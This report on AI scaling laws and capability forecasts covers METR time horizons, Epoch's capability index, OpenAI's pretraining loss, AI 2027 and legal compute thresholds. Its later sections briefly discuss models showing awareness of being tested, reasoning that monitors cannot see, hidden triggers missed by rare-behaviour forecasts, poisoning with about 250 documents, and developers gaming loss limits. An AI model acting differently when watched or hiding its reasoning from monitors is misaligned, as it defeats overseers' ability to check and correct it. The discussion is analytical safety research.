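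Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

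Some of the apparent speedup in 2024 may come from models crossing this easy stretch, but the growth since then cannot, because all of it was above that stretch. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a doubling every 3.4 months.

### Checking the forecast

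A simple backtest can start from March 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The table compares METR's estimates with the horizons projected from the original rate and from this newer one.

| Model | Date | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling | METR's estimate |
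|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.6 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.0 hours | 8.3 hours | 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | 7 hours | 47 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with David Rein, who co-wrote the original study.

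The seven-month forecast was too low every time, by a factor of almost four by November 2026. The 3.6-month rate did better, but METR estimated it after most of these models had come out, so the match doesn't prove that the rate can predict new results. METR's early caution about 2024 deserves more credit. A doubling every four months, in the middle of the range METR mentioned, gives 32 hours after twenty months.

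The 27 hours in the last row is not quite comparable with the other figures, because METR had run out of hard tasks and used a newer, harder set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise describes the old tasks as mostly saturated for measuring the 50 percent horizon.

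Combining the two sets gives misleading growth rates. From 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every seven months gives 29 hours by November, and doubling every 3.6 months gives 68. A backtest starting in February would therefore seem to support the rate that failed over the longer period.

More likely, the scale changed. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones that take people just as long, every model's horizon will be shorter on them. Working backward from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling gives about 5 hours for February 2026 and 35 minutes for March 2025. The corresponding horizons on the old tasks were 12 hours and one hour. These gaps are within the errors ErnestScribbler considered possible.

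The 27-hour estimate is strong evidence against a doubling time of seven months, because it was far above the forecast even though harder tasks should have lowered it. It is only weak evidence about whether horizons now double every three, four or five months. To join the series properly, METR would need a group of models that score well away from 0 and 100 percent on both task sets.

Extrapolating from a single jump is even riskier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, calculated that a one-month doubling time would raise horizons from 87 hours to 11,136 hours by the end of 2026. The post described this as unlikely, and the November measurements are far from that figure.

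### Eight curves and four measures

The time horizon covers mostly software tasks, so a change in its slope could be specific to software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and estimates both from the benchmark results. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 fixes the scale.

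Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
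- a line with at most one bend, placed wherever the data suggested
- five curves that steepen over time, from a mild logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

The study fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured its errors on later models, then repeated this with one more data point each time. The main criterion was the error over the next six months. The overall conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies.

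Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best fit came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models made a one-time jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. It also tests models under conditions that developers had not trained for, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

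This test is better than judging each curve by its fit to all the data, but it isn't a forecast made in advance, because nobody fitting curves in early 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A straight line and a hyperbola can be almost identical over six months and still give very different forecasts over three years.

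The timing of the break is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 and time-horizon growth by 40 percent in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, between the two dates. Heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer answers and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, so it is not possible to separate their effects using release dates alone.

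The frontier has risen at a nearly constant rate since September 2024. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

The scores can change when Epoch AI recalculates them. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier version and slightly behind it in a later one, though the difference was within the margin of error both times. The straight line may also arise partly because people write harder benchmarks when models master the old ones, and developers then train for the new ones. The ECI and the time horizon both depend heavily on coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so a break that appears in both is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

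### OpenAI's loss series

Loss does not hit a ceiling when questions become too easy, and a developer can measure it on the same text for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's measurements to support a proposal for shared limits on training. The measurements cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the log-perplexity in Pachocki's chart is the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

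overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values: about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of the typical probability assigned to the correct token, that is an increase from 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the series for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

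The ratio is so large partly because the first slope is so small, and progress over that period wasn't steady. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08 nats, about as much as the fitted line falls in the whole period before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The data look more like a step, a long plateau and a steep descent than a slow trend followed by a fast one.

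Several features of the measurement could distort this shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. That could hide real progress in 2024, but it could not by itself produce the descent in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a different artifact, because recent models train on more code and the test text is code. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

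### A delayed effort or faster research

If the descent is real, one explanation is that AI now speeds up the research behind pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic one. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems and released a model known as Spud around March 2026, close to METR's break. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving those problems also let OpenAI use the larger computers it already had. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which was enough time for another large training run.

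gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that any other explanation should have to beat it. The published numbers fit it reasonably well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 about three and a half years later, loss fell by 0.15 nats, or 0.043 a year. Averaging over the stall and the recovery in this way gives a pace twice the early slope and little more than a quarter of the recent one.

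*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, is now the company's chief science officer. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's interpretation, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

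A delayed effort at OpenAI would explain this contrast, because Anthropic never stalled and so had no catching up to do. It would not explain any acceleration at Anthropic. The slopes also aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different test text.

The next models will help distinguish the two explanations. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's loss will fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the average pace since GPT-4, that will take about 17 months. But even a fast fall could come from a sudden increase in spending, so Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published.

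### Equal loss, unequal ability

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar index that METR maintains, shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In 2024, the ECI accelerated while OpenAI's loss stayed flat.

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of capability rising without a matching fall in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports about the same loss for both models but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's own table lists the scores as 128.8 and 147.1. Even the smaller gap, 18 points, equals three years of progress at the rate before reasoning models. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured.

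Equal losses would be unsurprising if the two models share a base model. In AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, outsiders guess that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of a few base models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Kaplan describes the same pattern more generally, with large-scale reinforcement learning bringing big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss.

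*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much of open models' progress is not reflected in their base models' loss. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models from their base models' loss and their release dates. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved.

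The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection, at least for open models. Ivanov also corrected for differences between tokenizers. But the release date in this calculation stands in for every factor except loss, so the 6.9 points cannot all be credited to reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. Ivanov also cites Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier as 16.6 points a year instead of 14, which could reflect newer models, recalculated scores or both.

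In a December 5 research note, METR proposed that the mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll. A model that uses a long chain of thought well scores higher on benchmarks that allow one, even if its base model predicts text no better than before. Both indices allow long chains of thought, and the balance between predicting text and using extra tokens has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

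Suppose that better use of output adds 12 points to an index in one year and lower loss adds 2. The next year, they add 5 and 9. The index rises by 14 points in both years, even though loss improves much faster in the second.

The hypothesis fits GPT-4o and o3 well, but it fits early 2026 only if gains from longer output slowed at about the time gains from loss sped up. That could be a coincidence, or it could be because both kinds of training compete for the same computers and researchers. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

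### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to judge the conclusion largely from a chart of capability scores.

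nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different reading of the public part of that evidence. The 2024 break in the ECI frontier was really a break in OpenAI's models, which then led the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI researchers had doubled it again in 2025, some company should now be moving four times as fast as before. Instead, each company sped up once. The simplest explanation, on this view, is that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later than it reached OpenAI.

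Epoch AI's table allows a rough check. These rates are simply the difference between two scores divided by the time between releases.

| Company | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 |
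| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22.4 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.7, while OpenAI's hardly changed. This weakens the case that coding agents caused the speedup, since OpenAI's researchers had them too. But the error margins on the scores could move the last rate by about five points either way, and the rates also depend on the choice of endpoints. Anthropic's first period contains a fast year up to early 2025 and a slow half-year after it, so part of the later speedup may be a recovery from that slow half-year.

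METR also had evidence that is not in the table. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites METR's statement that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against a simple increase in spending as the cause. It doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without growing its total compute any faster.

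dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. If the acceleration instead began with Claude Opus 4.5, no jump is needed. dprkay leans toward a speedup of about 1.5 times for much of 2026, rising to two only recently, and adds that it could all be noise, given the very large error bars. Hiring is another possible cause, since two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment named it as one of the biggest factors.

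### Data that would decide

Plotting more releases on the same charts would be a slow way to tell the explanations apart, because several of them predict similar curves for the next few releases. However, each makes a more precise prediction about something the companies already measure.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining at OpenAI | The 2026 models fit the older relationship between loss and compute, allowing for two years of ordinary research | Training compute for the 13 base models |
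| AI speeds up research | The compute needed to reach a given loss or score falls faster than before, and keeps falling faster at every company with good agents | Repeated small training runs with each month's best recipe |
| Reinforcement learning arrived at different times | Each company's scores at a fixed loss speed up once, as its reinforcement learning grows | Compute for each stage of training, and which models share a base model |
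| Better use of output tokens | With a short, fixed limit on output, scores break when loss does | Benchmark scores at several output limits |
| A measurement artifact | The break shrinks or disappears on other text | Loss per character on several kinds of new text |

Outsiders can do only what the fourth row describes, since anyone with access to the models can limit their output. The second row would come closest to a scaling-law experiment, because it holds compute fixed and changes only the recipe. METR's access to Anthropic shows that an independent group can examine such data without publishing all of it, but because of the redactions, other researchers cannot check whether the data rule out a late arrival of reinforcement learning.

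## Safety forecasts and rules that rely on these laws

Forecasters combine scaling laws and capability trends with assumptions about spending and research to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Lawmakers and AI companies use the same empirical laws to decide which models need extra safeguards. If one of these empirical laws is wrong, the forecast gives the wrong date or the rule covers the wrong models.

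### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's estimates of the compute needed to produce a human mind ranged from about 10^24 FLOP, for one brain from birth to adulthood, to about 10^41 FLOP, for all nervous systems over the course of evolution. The report then projected how soon better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that much compute affordable. Its median date was around 2050.

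The middle anchors, which assume a neural network roughly as large as a brain, use a scaling law to estimate how much training data the network needs. Cotra assumed that data grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. Under the later Chinchilla result, data grows in proportion to N. Over three orders of magnitude of model size, that difference quadruples the data and the compute, which would delay the forecast by about a year and a half at the report's growth rates. This factor of four is a small error compared with the 17 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors.

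The assumed rate of algorithmic progress caused a larger error in the forecast. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, or a factor of about 5 over six years. Patel and Han's comparison of small models implies a factor of 44 between 2019 and 2025, if the gains from data and from recipes are multiplied. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to about 2040.

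### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) replaced the biological comparisons with the Chinchilla formula. It assumes a model is as good as a scientist once a reader cannot tell its papers from a scientist's. The research group Convergence Analysis explained the method in 2024 and reran its code with corrected constants.

The law enters through the loss above the floor, L − E. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, L − E is the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gains about who wrote a text. Moving from even odds to 90 percent certainty takes ln 9, or 2.2 nats, so the judge needs about

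k = 2.2 / (L − E)

tokens. Human judges are slower, and Epoch AI's guesses for how much slower ran from 6.6 to 433 times.

If a paper has 10,000 tokens and people need 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, a model passes when k is at least 200, which requires a loss within 0.011 nats of the floor. With DeepMind's original constants, a compute-optimal model needs about 1.7×10^32 FLOP to reach that loss. With the refitted constants, it needs 1.7×10^30 FLOP, a hundredth as much, because the loss starts closer to the floor and approaches it faster.

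Convergence Analysis found a change of the same size in Epoch AI's own code:

| Constants | Median compute needed (FLOP) | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original | 10^36 | 10% | 43% | 2054 |
| Refit without the five outlying runs | 10^34 | 19% | 62% | 2044 |
| Refit with those runs | 10^33 | 24% | 69% | 2040 |

A faulty curve fit had therefore moved the median at least ten years later. Epoch AI's interactive version, which seems to use different assumptions about the judge and the length of text, gave a median of 2033 even with the original constants.

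Those guesses affect the forecast more than the correction does. When Convergence Analysis required the model to pass as human over about ten papers' worth of text instead of one, the interactive version's median moved from 2033 to 2057. With the refitted exponents, shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size takes about 400,000 times the compute. If human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one, the median becomes 2076.

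The floor is another weak point because its standard error in the refit is 0.03 nats, nearly three times the 0.011-nat gap in the example. If the true floor is 0.03 nats lower, an ideal judge would identify the same model after 54 tokens instead of 200.

The interactive version gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025. Transformative AI did not arrive by then, but this is very weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. Epoch AI also called its compute estimate an upper bound, since AI could transform society without passing for a human author. The reasoning models support this caveat, because they became much more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss.

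### AI 2027 and the time horizon

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research. One of the supporting forecasts extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length at which AI could take over all coding. The date it predicts depends on how quickly the horizon doubles and how long a horizon is assumed to be needed for full automation.

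Going from 27 hours, the highest recent estimate, to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is a 6.2-fold increase, or 2.6 doublings. That takes 18 months, until May 2028, at the original doubling time of seven months, or 9.5 months, until September 2027, at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
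|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2.6 | 18 months | 9.5 months |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 4.6 | 32 months | 17 months |
| Ten-year tasks, 50% success | 9.5 | 67 months | 34 months |

The second row assumes a success curve with a steepness of 1, which makes the 80 percent horizon a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Requiring higher reliability delays the date by almost as much as returning to the slower rate. If the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, the date moves by another 1.2 doubling times.

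Some versions of the *AI 2027* forecast also assumed that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the month-long horizon arrives after 8.7 months instead of 9.5, a difference too small to detect. But the infinite series of doublings then takes only 36 months in total, so any horizon, even a million years, arrives before the end of 2029.

The scenario's record so far is mixed. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. Its next forecasting model, released in December 2025, put full coding automation about three years later than the earlier model had. One of the developers used a median doubling time of 5.5 months and assumed that AI was making software research only 1.1 times as fast, and both inputs now look too slow.

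In the original scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026. This is close to METR's October estimate for Anthropic, although the two measures differ and the cause of Anthropic's speedup is disputed. The scenario's compute forecast was much less accurate. Its leading model of late 2025 used 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times as much as most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The main prediction is for March 2027, so nobody can score it yet.

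### Legal compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposes extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both rely on the law that loss falls with compute and on the assumption that models with lower loss are more dangerous. Regulators like using compute as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

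The US executive order of October 2023 set a limit of 10^26 FLOP that applies whatever the training recipe, while the scaling law describes a fixed recipe. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP removes a third of the loss above the floor. A better recipe that removes the same third would give a 10^25 FLOP model the loss that once took 10^26. At the pace implied by Patel and Han's small models, recipes and data improve that much in a little over three and a half years. By mid-2027, a model trained with a tenth of the compute limit would therefore reach the same loss as a model trained at the limit in October 2023.

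Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic had supported the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 as a starting point but has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

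机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on a single run does not count this compute, although SB 53 does count the compute used to fine-tune a model.

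The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute, smaller clusters that are easy to hide become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could still exceed 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. These guesses illustrate why a statement about most models doesn't establish how much compute the most dangerous ones need.

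Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more models under the law but would not make compute a better guide to which are dangerous. The EU rule partly addresses this problem because its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below it.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which either an observed or an expected speedup can meet. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, and that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

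Here the trend itself triggers the safeguards. If the trend overestimates progress, Anthropic takes precautions before it needs them, but if the company waited for proof and the trend was right, the precautions would come late. Waiting is riskier when progress is faster. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the time horizon grows 3.2-fold in the meantime at a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with 1.8-fold at seven months.

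The drawback is that outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation. Even METR, which saw internal data, reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. A company allowed to act on its own expectations could also predict slow progress when a threshold would be inconvenient. Such a rule would be easier to trust if the company had to publish a dated forecast and later compare it with the result.

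### Limits on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a different measure, under which developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and for required safeguards before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

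Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better data and algorithms. It also does not saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, when some of the risks may arise. Pachocki also argues that it could serve as a warning of abilities nobody has yet tested for.

To choose a limit, however, a regulator needs a law that connects loss to dangerous abilities. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's observation, made after the fact, that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8 on OpenAI's scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Research on emergence supports this objection, because the loss at which models start to improve on a test depends on the training data.

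Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures from Anthropic's charts, where the capability score comes from the company's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
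| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by adding a second training objective. Reinforcement learning could then produce a final model that is just as good. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. Kaplan's own 2020 study gives some support to this point, because its learning-rate schedule raised the losses by mistake, and a developer could do the same deliberately to get around a regulation.

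The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in one can reward bad behavior. As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four models that had the same post-training. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

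Four models are thin support for a law, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show awareness that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score. Models with a lower loss can also do more without written reasoning, which is a risk because it makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve too, but no figures show that they will keep up.

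The first objection is the most serious because it applies even if developers act in good faith, but it is an objection to using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index would be harder to game because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie. But it depends on benchmarks that saturate and scores that change when recalculated. Loss would still need separate limits for each company because Anthropic and OpenAI measure it on different text. Anthropic's values fall from 0.313 to 0.225, and OpenAI's from about 0.99 to 0.73.

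### Forecasting rare behaviors

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used small tests to predict behavior that might appear only at that scale. For each prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would respond harmfully, such as by giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be far too low for a single answer to reveal.

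They then looked only at the riskiest prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums in large samples, suggests that the highest p among n prompts should roughly follow

−ln p = c·n^(−b)

where c and b are fitted constants. OpenAI had used the same form to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, with compute in place of n.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln p by 0.83. Among a million prompts, the riskiest would have a chance of about one in 800. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

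Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts. About 86 percent of their forecasts for the riskiest prompt came within a factor of ten of the measured value. This is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to certify that a model's risk is just below a limit.

This method avoids the problem that made many scaling laws fail, because it extrapolates over prompts for one fixed model instead of over models. But the test prompts must come from the same distribution as the real ones, and attackers who adapt their prompts will break that condition. If only one prompt in ten million contains a trigger for some hidden behavior, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost never include the trigger, and the fitted tail will not reveal the behavior. Each new version of the model also needs a new test.

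### Wider margins or weaker alarms

Some people conclude from the failures of these laws that society needs wider safety margins, while others think the failures weaken alarming forecasts as much as reassuring ones.

The second conclusion is right about the evidence. There is no better reason to trust the seven-month doubling time than the 3.6-month one, and doubts about the Chinchilla constants apply equally to a median of 2054 and one of 2040. But a decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that regulators need 12 months to prepare for AI that can do month-long tasks. If they were sure that such AI was 18 months away, they could wait six months before starting. If it is equally likely to be 18 or 9.5 months away, the average still leaves almost two months to spare, but there is an even chance that they are already too late. Uncertainty is then a reason to start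 sooner, provided that being late does more harm than being early.

That proviso needs its own argument, because unnecessary delays also do harm. Unreliable forecasts don't justify an arbitrarily large margin either. The recorded errors are a better starting point for setting its size. They were almost fourfold for time horizons over 20 months and tenfold for most forecasts of rare behavior. A margin also helps only if the rule measures the right thing. A stricter limit on loss, for example, would still leave o3 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order.

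Past errors did not run equally in both directions.

| Prediction or assumption | Later evidence | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needs halve every 2–3 years (Cotra) | About every 13 months in small models | Progress too slow |
| Median of 2054 with the original Chinchilla constants | 2044 or 2040 with corrected constants | Date too late |
| Time horizons double every seven months | Almost four times too low by November 2026 | Progress too slow |
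| *AI 2027*'s pace for 2025 | About 65 percent of that pace | Progress too fast |
| GPT-4 would do worse on Hindsight Neglect | 100 percent correct | Too pessimistic about the model |
| Larger models are more sycophantic | No consistent trend | Too alarming |
| Larger models are harder to poison | About 250 documents work at each size tested | Too reassuring |

Forecasts of general capability have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, so the record supports allowing for capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast. However, the forecasts' errors are not independent. The 2024 acceleration described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* would make several older forecasts too slow at once, and a stall in compute budgets could make today's forecasts too fast all at once.

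Predictions that a specific behavior would worsen with scale were more often too pessimistic than too optimistic, although the poisoning result shows that reassuring assumptions can also be wrong. Measuring those behaviors again on each model is more useful than widening the margin around an old trend.
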